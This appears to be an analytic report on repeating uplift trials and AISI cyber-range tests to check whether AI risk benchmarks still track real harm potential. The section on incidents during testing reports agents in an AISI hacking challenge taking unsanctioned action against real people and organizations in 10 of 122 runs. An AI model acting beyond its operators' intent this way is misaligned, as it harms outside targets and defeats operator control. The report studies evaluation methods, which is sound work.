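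Models did not improve novices' scores on one task set, a long exercise in virology design. Novices averaged 58.2% without models and 53.4% with them, which was not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models didn't help because all participants had been given the key published paper, so nobody had to search for it. Only about 15 people did the exercise. The instructions also omitted a required part of the last question, which makes it hard to compare participants' scores with those of models working alone. This result is too weak to show that models cannot help with such work.

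One drawback of the study as an anchor is that most of its outcomes are themselves benchmark scores. A participant who copied a strong model's answers would get roughly that model's score, so the study measures how much of a model's performance is retained when a novice uses it. This is a real step between a benchmark score and harm, but it comes well before laboratory work.

### How both results can be true

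| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, half from biological fields | 57 novices, of whom 47 had scientific backgrounds and could program |
| Setting | Physical laboratory, eight weeks | Computer, up to 13 hours for the longest task |
| Models | Current models from three developers in mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | A similar range, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
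| Outcome | Laboratory samples and measurements that met a set standard | Correct answers, designs or code |
| Main result | 5.2% completed the core tasks with models, 6.6% without | Accuracy over 17% with models, about 5% without |

The two studies used many of the same models, so newer or better models cannot account for the difference. The tasks are a more likely cause, because a correct answer completes a task in the computer-based study, while laboratory tasks require further work after it.

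The laboratory outcome also required several successes in a row, which can hide a gain at any one step. For example, if access to models raised success at cell culture from 55% to 69%, and one in ten of the people who succeeded there also completed the other two tasks, overall completion would rise from 5.5% to 6.9%. That increase of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 14 at the first step, would be far too small for a trial of 153 people to detect.

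Part of the contrast comes from the choice of scale. In cell culture, the model group's success rate was 13.5 percentage points higher than the internet group's, slightly more than the difference of about 12 points in the computer-based study. The ratios differ much more, at 1.25 for cell culture and about 3.5 for the computer-based study, because more than half of the internet group could culture cells without the model, while hardly anyone could answer the biology questions unaided.

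### Developers' own trials

Most of the other evidence comes from AI developers, who usually report their trials in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed the public results up to Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

| Developer and source | Task | Sample size | Performance ratio, with model to without |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 study | Research tasks for creating a biological threat | 100 (25 per condition) | 1.15, not significant |
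| Meta, Llama 3 report | Planning chemical or biological attacks | Not given | No ratio, not significant |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet card | Planning to acquire bioweapons | Not given | 2.1, significant |
| Anthropic, scaling policy, March 2025 | Answering questions about weapons of mass destruction | 30 (10 per condition) | No ratio, not significant |
| Anthropic, safeguards report, May 2025 | Acquiring infectious virus | 24 (8 per condition) | No ratio, not significant |
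| Anthropic, Claude 4 card | Planning to acquire bioweapons | Not given | Opus 4: 2.5, significant; Sonnet 4: 1.7 and Sonnet 3.7: 1.5, neither significant |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.5 card | Reconstructing a virus | Not given | Opus 4.5: 1.97; Opus 4: 1.82; Sonnet 3.7: 1.32 |

These trials are hard to use as anchors. The published sample sizes are usually tiny, and Zhang and colleagues describe groups of 8 to 10 people as typical of earlier work. Several of the ratios compare marks for written plans. A plan that earns twice the marks is not twice as likely to work, so these ratios are not equivalent to the ratios of success rates from Active Site. An independent RAND study with similar limits compared attack plans from 15 teams and found a ratio of 0.94, which was not statistically significant.

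Anthropic reported a significant ratio of 2.1 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When it tested the same kind of planning again for the Claude 4 card, the ratio was 1.5 and not significant. Because the model was nominally the same, the difference probably reflects different participants, graders or procedures, or just chance. An analyst who had recorded 2.1 as the expected value would have seen a large negative residual with no change in the model. Anchor studies this noisy can easily produce a false signal that the benchmark has stopped tracking real harm potential.

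The Opus 4.5 card compares three models on one task, and the ratios rise from the oldest model to the newest. The rise is worrying, but a benchmark whose scores rose to match would still be tracking harm potential.

### The difference between a gap and drift

A gap is a mismatch between what a benchmark suggests and what an anchor study finds at one date. It is a validity problem, meaning that the benchmark measures something other than the outcome of interest. Drift is a change over time in the relationship between benchmark results and anchor study findings, and if large enough, it becomes proxy breakdown. One anchor study can reveal a gap, but detecting drift requires at least two with comparable designs, conducted at different dates.

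In the Active Site trial, the share of participants who completed the core tasks was 1.4 percentage points lower in the model group than in the internet group. The closest thing to a prior prediction is a survey in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) expected 27% of the model group and 12% of the internet group to complete those tasks, a gain of 15 points. In percentage points, the forecast was clearly too high, because a standard approximation puts the upper end of the 95% interval for the difference at about 6. The forecast ratio of 2.25 is just inside the trial's interval for the ratio. Nobody had fitted a curve to earlier anchor results, so there was no baseline relationship for the trial to contradict.

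If an identical trial two years later again found a gain about 16 points below the benchmark's prediction, the gap would be stable, and analysts could keep using the benchmark by subtracting 16 points from its predictions. But if the benchmark predicted a gain of 25 points for the newer models and the second trial found 29, the residual would have moved from about −16 to +4. An analyst who had subtracted 16 points would have predicted a gain of only 9, which is 20 points too low.

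In 2025 the benchmarks seemed to overstate how much models would help novices. If bad advice caused much of the gap between scores and actual help, and newer models give better advice, uplift could rise faster than scores, especially on benchmarks that are already close to saturation. People who had learned to discount high scores would then start to underestimate the risk.

No biology anchor appears to have a published repeat with the same design. Anthropic's planning trials come closest, but their public summaries don't give enough detail to establish that the designs matched. There also seems to be no public laboratory trial that used 2026 models. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues still treated uplift studies with more advanced models as future work.

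The existing studies are hard to combine into a trend because they used different measures, tasks and participants. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial, published in January 2024, reported a ratio of average accuracy scores (1.15), while Zhang and colleagues reported an odds ratio (4.16) two years later. The increase may be real, but we can't tell from those two numbers how large it is or whether benchmark scores predicted it.

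Even a perfect repeat of the Active Site trial would not settle which benchmark score to compare with the trial's result. Participants could switch between several models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to them partway through, so the result reflects a changing collection of models that has no single score. To place the result on a baseline, analysts would have to choose a score to represent the collection, such as that of its strongest model or an average weighted by use, and then make the same choice for the repeat.

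In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a repeat of the study found a fivefold uplift.

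## What anchor measurements in software and hacking have found

Researchers in software and hacking have come closer than those in biology to repeating an anchor study. METR ran two trials of whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests successive models on the same simulated network attack. Results in both fields changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026. Neither series establishes proxy breakdown, because nobody had recorded beforehand what outcome a given benchmark score implied.

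### METR's developer trials

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The developers chose the tasks, and METR then randomly assigned each one to allow or forbid AI. Each developer therefore worked under both conditions, which reduces the noise from differences in skill.

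Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the real programming issues in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark without human help. METR studies programming speed because faster programming could accelerate AI research, though it is not itself a harm. The trial is useful here mainly because METR tried to repeat it (METR, 2026).

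| | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Period | February to June 2025 | From August 2025 |
| Developers | 16 | 57, including 10 from the first trial |
| Tasks | 246 | More than 800 |
| Pay | $150 an hour | $50 an hour |
| Change in time taken with AI (confidence interval) | +19% (+2% to +39%) | Returning developers: −18% (−38% to +9%); new developers: −4% (−15% to +9%) |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither shows on its own that AI made developers faster. The evidence of a change between the trials is a little stronger. If these are 95% intervals and the estimates are independent, the difference from the first trial is 37 percentage points for returning developers, with an interval of roughly 7 to 67, and 23 points for new developers, with an interval of roughly 1 to 45. These calculations are approximate because the returning developers also contributed to the first estimate.

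METR considers the second trial an unreliable guide to the current effect of AI. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and the pay cut probably made this worse. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task took.

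Withholding tasks can greatly reduce the measured benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, AI saves 10% of the time on 60 tasks and 50% on another 40, all of equal length. The average saving is 26%, but if developers withhold 30 of the second group, the trial will measure only about 16%. METR therefore thinks its estimate is probably a lower bound on the speedup. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), reports speedups of 5% to 25%, depending on the context.

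Some selection had already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes withholding tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. A constant bias would largely cancel out in a comparison of the two trials, but this one probably grew as the tools improved. That is a serious problem for an anchor, because the trial misses more of the uplift as models provide more of it, and the residual can stay reassuringly small. Biology trials could have the same problem if volunteers become unwilling to spend weeks in a group without AI.

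METR is considering several changes, including shorter experiments with higher pay, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to one condition throughout. Fixed tasks would stop developers from withholding work but make the results harder to compare with those from 2025. Questionnaires are another option. People struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, so METR (2026) calls questionnaires a "flawed but useful complement" to other evidence.

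### Code that passes tests but fails review

A high SWE-bench score may not translate into faster work if the benchmark accepts code that a real project would reject. METR (2026) tested this by having four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project's code, review 296 changes written by five models. The oldest model was from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

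The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's approval rate by 68%, so a model with 34% approval gets an adjusted score of 50%. On average, adjusted approval was 24.2 percentage points lower than the automated score (standard error 2.7). The maintainers would not have accepted roughly half of the changes that passed the automated tests.

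This is strong evidence of a gap, but the evidence of drift is much weaker. Adjusted approval rose more slowly than the automated score, by 9.6 percentage points a year, with a standard error of 5.5 and a 95% interval of about −1 to 20. When METR included only models that were state of the art at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, approval rose faster than the automated score.

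The choice of scale also affects the result. Without the adjustment for human-written changes, the difference in growth is 15.5 points a year (standard error 4.6), which is statistically significant. The adjustment is reasonable because maintainers are inconsistent, but METR's intervals leave out the uncertainty in the 68% figure. With only 47 human-written changes, the true rate could plausibly be from 55% to 81%. A model with 34% approval could then have an adjusted score from 42% to 62%.

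If the gap is widening, SWE-bench increasingly overstates how useful models are, which would tend to cause false alarms rather than false reassurance. The models may still be able to write acceptable code, since each had a single attempt with no feedback, and METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. OpenAI has pointed out that the benchmark's own tests are another source of error. METR says the gap makes the slowdown in its first trial slightly less surprising.

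### The 32-step network attack

AISI tests hacking ability mainly with narrow tasks and cyber ranges. In a narrow task, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained system. In a cyber range, it must carry out a whole attack on a simulated network, moving from one machine to another. Ranges are closer to real attacks, so they can serve as an anchor for the narrow tasks. However, they measure what a model can do alone, not how much it helps a human attacker.

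One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. Counting only finished attacks would have shown no progress before Mythos Preview, even though Opus 4.6 already completed half the steps on average.

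AISI then tested a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Mythos Preview, which finished 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. With so few attempts, the improvement from 3 to 6 could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test, P = 0.37). But the newer checkpoint also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no model had finished that range before. A baseline should therefore record the exact checkpoint as well as the model's name.

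The range has no active defenders, and actions that would trigger a security alert carry no penalty. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones. A proxy that predicts results on this range could still fail to predict success against an organization with a competent security team.

Results on narrow tasks do not always predict results on the range either. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, matched Opus 4.6 on narrow tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on The Last Ones. AISI gives the range comparison less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

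### Revised trends and a growing residual

AISI also uses the narrow tasks to estimate a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long human experts would take. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every 8 months, which multiplies it by about 2.8 over a year. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which multiplies the horizon by about 5.9 over a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

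This is in effect a growing residual in public data, but its predictor is time, whereas the residuals defined earlier used a benchmark score. Models can improve faster than expected while the narrow tasks still predict range results, and there is some evidence that this happened. On AISI's expert-level narrow tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 71.4%, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The two highest scorers were also the first two models to finish The Last Ones. Their departure from the trend is a good reason to run new anchor studies, but it is not a breakdown of the proxy.

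Refitting the trend after every release would shrink this residual, but AISI's post gives both earlier estimates, so readers can compare Mythos Preview with both the slower trend and the revised one. If the 4.7-month doubling time had held exactly, a forecast that assumed 8 months would still have been too low by a factor of about two after a year.

The February estimate did not depend heavily on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. The size of the later jump is much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take a human expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) per task, so the data set hardly any upper limit on its time horizon. Without the token limit, success rates are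 too high for AISI to calculate a horizon.

### The December 2026 result

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no deliberately planted route to the target. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run, 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 for GPT-6 Astra, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI had revised its forecasts upward throughout the year, but progress still outpaced them, according to cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*.

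The failed forecast is more informative than a trend fitted afterwards, but some of the forecast error may have arisen because the test was easier than planned. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's explanation that a setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than intended. The setup error is less likely to explain why the Astra models differed from GPT-5.6 Sol, which presumably had the same extra access. AISI plans to test starting positions both inside and outside the network, which should show how much the access mattered.

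Other conditions also limit what the result implies about real attacks. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said the result did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organization. It also said the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. AISI calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

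Success rates of 0% and 100% also give little information about how large the improvement was. Time and cost still separate the two Astra models. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Tests with a wider spread of difficulty help too. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34, a larger improvement than on the company's other two sets of tests.

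### Incidents during testing

In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several incidents across the sector in which agents being evaluated did things their operators did not intend.

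Incidents like these provide unplanned evidence about outcomes. One confirmed intrusion into a real system can refute a claim that a model is incapable of it. The frequency of incidents is much harder to interpret. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. Without internet access, the same models could not have reached outside targets. The frequency also depends on how models behave, since a very capable model that kept to its assigned task would add nothing to the count.

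Changes in the number of incidents over time are also hard to interpret. AISI has since tightened internet access and begun monitoring evaluations as they run. Tighter access could reduce incidents even as models become more capable, and monitoring could lead AISI to notice incidents it would previously have missed. There is also no public count of comparable tests without incidents. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department, but these are also hard to use because they might have succeeded without AI.

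New security rules can affect planned anchors as well. AISI had provided internet access in the July challenge because real attackers have it, but it ran Zero Energy offline. If a model performs worse without the internet, comparing its offline result with a baseline from online tests would produce a negative residual, which analysts could misread as a sign that the benchmark had begun to overstate harm potential.

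## Repeating an anchor study so that its results can be compared

AISI's switch to offline testing changed the conditions of an anchor measurement without changing any model. Many more conditions can change when a human trial is repeated a year later. Analysts who ignore these changes may blame the benchmark for a difference caused by the participants, the tasks or the marking. Researchers have to prepare most of the remedies during the first trial, often before they know whether there will be a second.

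### Why results change when the model has not

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running uplift trials. One interviewee called comparison over time "very difficult", because even the same participants would know language models better six months later. Another expected a complete beginner to gain little from a model, but thought the same person might do much better after six months of practice.

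Changes in the control group can lower uplift instead. Its members are supposed to work without AI, but search engines now show AI-written answers above their results. Active Site blocked these answers, but 4 of the 76 people in its internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding those four did not change the study's conclusions. Ordinary web pages written by AI are much harder to block. If the control group's success rate rises from 10% to 15% while the model group stays at 30%, uplift falls from 20 points to 15, and the benchmark will seem to overstate harm potential.

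Scoring standards can also change. Hong and colleagues cut the yield that counted as successful virus production to a fifth of the planned figure. They did this after the trial had ended but before they knew which group had made which sample, so the change did not favour either group. But a repeat that used the planned figure would count fewer successes.

The model may change without notice. One of Paskov's interviewees saw more refusals from "the same exact model" after an update, and the earlier version was no longer available. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) warns that even a new user interface could raise or lower uplift.

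Large first results also tend to shrink when a study is repeated. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that repeated studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals. If a baseline relies on trials that became known for striking results, analysts should expect negative residuals later even if nothing has changed.

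### How examiners compare different tests

Examination boards that set a new paper every year have a similar problem. If this year's candidates score higher than last year's, they may be more able or the paper may be easier. Test equating is a set of methods for separating these explanations and putting both years' scores on one scale.

Exam boards can have some people sit both the old and the new paper. If these people average 60 on the old one and 66 on the new one, the new paper is about 6 points easier. Boards can also repeat some questions in both papers. If this year's candidates do no better on the repeated questions but score higher overall, the rest of the paper has probably become easier.

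In an uplift trial, the model is like an exam candidate, and the tasks, participants and graders together are like the exam. An old model that researchers include in both trials is therefore a common examinee, and the tasks they reuse are common items. A model with fixed parameters is better than a human candidate in one respect, because it learns nothing from the first test.

Participants can also return for a repeat study, as ten developers did in METR's second trial. Vaccaro and colleagues want funders to support studies that follow the same users across model generations. Reusing participants is less useful in laboratory trials, because someone who has spent eight weeks learning to grow cells is no longer a novice.

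### An old model as a bridge

A bridge is an old model included in a new trial. In the invented example from earlier, a trial of a model that scored 80 found 8.6 points more uplift than the baseline predicted. Suppose this trial also included a group using the old model, which had scored 70 and been tested in an earlier trial.

| Group | First trial | Second trial |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 10% | 12% |
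| Old model (score 70) | 29% (uplift 19) | 39% (uplift 27) |
| New model (score 80) | Not tested | 44% (uplift 32) |

The old model's uplift rose by 8 points although the model was the same, so something else about the trial must have changed. The new model's uplift was 5 points higher than the old one's in the second trial, and the baseline predicts 3.8 for a 10-point difference in score, so only 1.2 points of the new model's residual are specific to it. The other 7.4 points are the old model's residual in the same trial (27 − 19.6).

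If the old model had added 19 points again, the new model's lead would have been 13 points, 9.2 more than predicted. The participants would then appear unchanged, and the benchmark would have failed to measure something about the new model.

Subtracting the same control rate from both models' rates leaves the difference between them unchanged, so AI answers in the control group's search results cannot distort the comparison.

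The result in the table is not reassuring, though, because the bridge does not show whether the old model's extra 8 points came from lenient marking, which would be an artefact, or from more skilful participants. If attackers have also become more skilful, both models are more dangerous than the baseline implies. That would be a shift in level, and a release decision should then use the full 32 points.

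A third group of equal size increases the number of participants by half. Even then, with 100 people per group, the standard error of the old model's change in uplift is about 8 points, as large as the change. Halving the standard error would take 400 people per group.

Anthropic's planning trials come close to repeating an anchor study, because the later results include a second one for Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside Claude Opus 4's. Opus 4's performance ratio of 2.5 is 19% higher than Sonnet's original 2.1, but 67% higher than Sonnet's later 1.5. The second comparison is more trustworthy if both groups had the same tasks and graders, but it is probably still imprecise.

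A bridge also assumes that whatever changed affected both models equally. Practice in directing AI agents, for example, might help people more with a new model than with an old one. Participants will also notice if their model is out of date, and may try less hard or secretly use a better one. Adding a second old model would help check the assumption, but it requires another group of participants.

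Once a developer retires the old model, researchers can no longer use it as a bridge between trials, and a newer version under the same name is not a substitute. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers guarantee fixed versions for the length of a study and offer researchers secure access to saved versions, but a bridge needs that access to last for years. Researchers can reduce the risk by including an open-weight model in the first trial and keeping a copy, even if stronger closed models exist. They can also link trials in a chain, with model A in the first and second trials and model B in the second and third. Errors accumulate along the chain, so two equally noisy, independent links together have a standard error about 1.4 times that of a single link.

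### Which tasks to keep

Keeping every task makes trials easier to compare, but tasks can leak. Hong and colleagues have published their tasks and success criteria, so participants in a repeat could look them up, and the text could enter a new model's training data. If researchers replace every task, the trials have no tasks in common for comparing results, so it is best to keep some and replace others.

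A bridge model helps reveal leaks if its training ended before the tasks became public. If the new model beats the old one by 12 points on the kept tasks but by only 4 on the replacements, training on leaked material is a likely explanation, although the replacements may be tasks on which better models help less. A leak on the internet would raise every group's scores on the kept tasks, including the control group's.

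Replacement tasks are expensive because their difficulty is hard to predict. Active Site planned for 18.8% of its internet group to complete the core tasks, but only 6.6% did, while cell culture was easier than expected. Some of Paskov's interviewees proposed shared task libraries to spread the cost. One suggested testing new tasks on AI agents first, which could expose faulty instructions but would not show how hard the tasks are for people.

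### Participants, graders and the system under test

Measuring participants' AI skill can help explain a change in the bridge result. Suppose the old model adds 35 points for skilled users and 15 for everyone else. If skilled users make up 20% of the first trial and 60% of the second, the model's average uplift rises from 19 points to 27, as in the example. Analysts can remove this effect by weighting the second trial to match the first trial's mix of skill levels. To do this, they need to give the same skill test before random assignment in both trials. Small subgroups will make the weighted result noisier.

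It is unclear how much this would help. Hong and colleagues found no clear evidence that prior experience with language models changed the models' effect on cell culture (P = 0.12). But experience is a rough measure of skill, and a short exercise with a fixed model would probably measure it better. Researchers can also give all participants the same training. Most people interviewed for *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, thought participants in safety trials should have AI training or experience. Repeating the original training makes trials more comparable, but it may understate what attackers have since learned.

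To check whether grading has changed, researchers can store written answers from the first trial and mix a sample of them with the new ones, without dates or group labels. If old answers that averaged 50 marks now average 56, the graders have become more generous by about 6 marks. This check takes extra grading time, and the stored answers must be kept secure because some may be attack plans. Graders may still recognize an older model's style. For laboratory work, researchers can keep the raw measurements so that analysts can apply the same success threshold to both trials.

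Researchers should report the control group's raw success rate as well as the uplift, so that readers can see which of the two groups changed. Paskov's interviewees also suggested an amnesty after the trial, in which participants could admit without penalty to using forbidden AI tools.

The benchmark score should come from the system that participants used, with the same model version, tools and safety filters. Developers often publish scores from a stronger setup. With the baseline slope of 0.38, a score that is 10 points too high raises predicted uplift by 3.8 points, which could hide a real increase in harm potential. Running the benchmark at both the start and end of the trial would also catch some unannounced changes to the model. This takes little effort when everyone uses one model. However, *STREAM (ChemBio)* notes that participants with several models can check one model's answers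 against another's, and scoring each model separately would miss that benefit.

### When to run the repeat

A developer can repeat a trial on fixed dates or after an event that might have changed the relationship, such as a new training method, access to new tools or a jump in the benchmark score. The table assumes that each trial tests one new model and includes a bridge. Without the bridge, a change in slope would look like a shift in level.

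| Form of breakdown | Fixed dates | New training method or tools | Jump in benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in level | Detectable at the next date | Missed if users have simply become more skilled | Missed if scores do not change |
| Change in slope | Detectable, but possibly late | Detectable if the method or tool caused it | Detectable if the steeper slope applies to the new model |
| Growing scatter | Missed until there are several trials | Missed until there are several trials | Missed until there are several trials |
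| Loss of rank order | Missed if developers test only the top scorer | Detectable if the method or tool caused it | Missed if a new model has a low score but high uplift |
| Ceiling on the score | Detectable at the next date | Missed if models improve through size alone | Missed, because the score has no room to jump |

A jump in the score is the easiest trigger to automate, but it protects poorly against false reassurance because harm potential can rise when the score does not. It also tends to select models whose scores were partly lucky, so their uplift will often be lower than the score predicts. Running the benchmark again after the trigger and using only the new score avoids this bias.

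Fixed dates are better for catching slow changes in users' skill, because no particular event marks them. It is probably sensible to set a deadline for the next trial, with triggers that can bring it forward. Ethical review, experiments and analysis could take weeks to months, according to *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. A trial that begins when a model is released may therefore produce results too late. Developers could get the protocol approved and recruit participants in advance. Vaccaro and colleagues also propose small, fast grants for urgent studies after unexpected jumps in capability.

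### Smaller anchors between full trials

Smaller studies can fill some of the gap between full trials, for example by repeating a single task on which many people succeed. Detecting a rise in the cell culture success rate from 55% to 69%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 185 people per group. Detecting the corresponding rise in completion of the whole sequence, from 5.5% to 6.9%, would take about 4,650 per group. However, a single-task study would miss improvements in the other tasks.

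Planning exercises are cheaper still. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a bioweapons acquisition plan, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. If individual marks have a standard deviation of half their average, a ratio of 2.1 between the average marks of two groups of ten has a 95% interval of roughly 1.4 to 3.3. Chance alone would then be enough to explain Anthropic's later result of 1.5 for the same model.

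Anthropic has also run virology uplift trials for successive models. *Section 2*, an online summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures for participants using that model and 6.6 for those using the older Opus 4.6. If both groups took part in the same trial, Opus 4.6 could be used to link that trial's results to those of earlier trials.

A developer that releases a tool in stages can compare users who have it with those still waiting, as one of Paskov's interviewees proposed. This is inexpensive and involves real users, but it is best suited to legitimate work such as programming, and the order of release must not depend on users' skill. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* also raises the possibility of deriving benchmarks from large trials, much like SecureBio's proposal to look for correlates of uplift.

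Each of these smaller studies is a proxy for the full trial, so researchers should run it alongside the full trial at least once, preferably on several models. After that, a disagreement between the small study and the benchmark would be a good reason to run the next full trial sooner. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because both could miss a change in a part of the work that only the full trial covers.

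## Testing for drift with only a few anchor results

Each repeated trial gives analysts one new result to compare with the baseline's prediction, and a developer might get only one a year. Statisticians designed most change-detection tests for factory and economic data, which include far more observations. With so few anchor results, these tests can detect very large changes but often miss smaller ones that would still matter for a release decision.

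### A single new result

In the five-model example, the baseline predicts an uplift of 23.4 points for a model that scores 80, with a 95% interval of 18.4 to 28.4. If the trial finds an uplift of 31 points, the residual is +7.6. The standard error of the prediction is 1.1 × √2.1, or about 1.6 points, so the residual is 4.8 standard errors and the trial result is well outside the interval.

If the analyst knew the true scatter and it followed a normal distribution, chance would produce a residual of 4.8 standard errors less than once in half a million trials. But the analyst has estimated the scatter from only five results, and allowing for that raises the probability to about 1 in 58. This is still good evidence of drift, but much weaker than it would be if the true scatter were known.

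The new trial may also be noisier than the earlier ones. Suppose its sampling error adds a standard error of 4 points, about what a trial with 200 people per group would have. The combined standard error is then √(1.6² + 4²), or 4.3 points, and the ratio falls from 4.8 to about 1.8. The 95% interval for the drift runs from about −1 to +16 points, so the result is compatible with either no change or a very dangerous one.

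The rule the analyst registered beforehand determines whether this counts as an alarm. The table uses the combined standard error of 4.3 points. Its last column shows the minimum detectable drift, which is the true change that the rule would detect 80% of the time.

| Alarm rule | Residual that raises an alarm | Minimum detectable drift |
|---|---|---|
| 5% false alarms, either direction | 8.4 points | 12.1 points |
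| 5% false alarms, upward only | 7.1 points | 10.7 points |
| 20% false alarms, upward only | 3.6 points | 7.2 points |

The residual of 7.6 triggers an alarm under the last two rules but not the first. False reassurance does more harm than a false alarm, so the 20% rule is easier to defend here than in most sciences. Even so, it would miss a true drift of 7 points about one time in five.

### How much change a biology trial could detect

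Real trials are noisier than this example. In the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiplied success on a typical laboratory task by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. Ratios are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where the interval runs from −0.30 to 0.96. Dividing its width by 3.92 gives a standard error of about 0.32.

A second trial with the same precision would also have a standard error of 0.32, so the difference between the two results would have a standard error of 0.32 × √2, or 0.46. A difference is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 times this, or 0.89 on the log scale, which means one ratio must be about 2.4 times the other. For an 80% chance of detecting a change, the true ratios must differ by a factor of about 3.6.

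If the first trial's estimate of 1.42 was right, the true ratio would therefore have to rise to about 5.1 before a repeat trial could reliably detect the change. Vaccaro and colleagues give a fivefold effect as an example of a worrying one, so a repeat of this size would reliably detect the change only when the models were already a serious concern.

These figures are approximate because they treat a Bayesian interval as if it came from a normal distribution. The interval also includes uncertainty about a hypothetical new task, some of which a repeat trial with the same tasks could avoid. The gain would probably be small, since the interval Hong and colleagues give for the three core tasks, 0.69 to 2.35, is nearly as wide. The comparison is much less precise without the Bayesian model. The interval for the observed completion rates was 0.24 to 2.62, and two trials that imprecise would need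 to differ about 5.4-fold for the difference to be significant and 11-fold for 80% power.

Low completion rates are the main reason the trial had less power than planned. With the planned rates of 18.8% for the internet group and 40.4% for the model group, about 75 people per group would have given it 90% power. Hong and colleagues calculate that at the internet group's actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had 73% power to detect a tripling of the odds of completion, equivalent to a rate of about 17.5% in the model group.

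Detecting a rise in completion from 6.6% to 13.2% within one trial would take roughly 250 people per group, with 80% power and a one-sided test at the 5% level. Detecting drift takes more people because it means comparing the uplift in two trials, each with its own control group. If models made no difference in the first trial and doubled completion in the second, each trial would need about 425 people per group, or 1,700 people in total.

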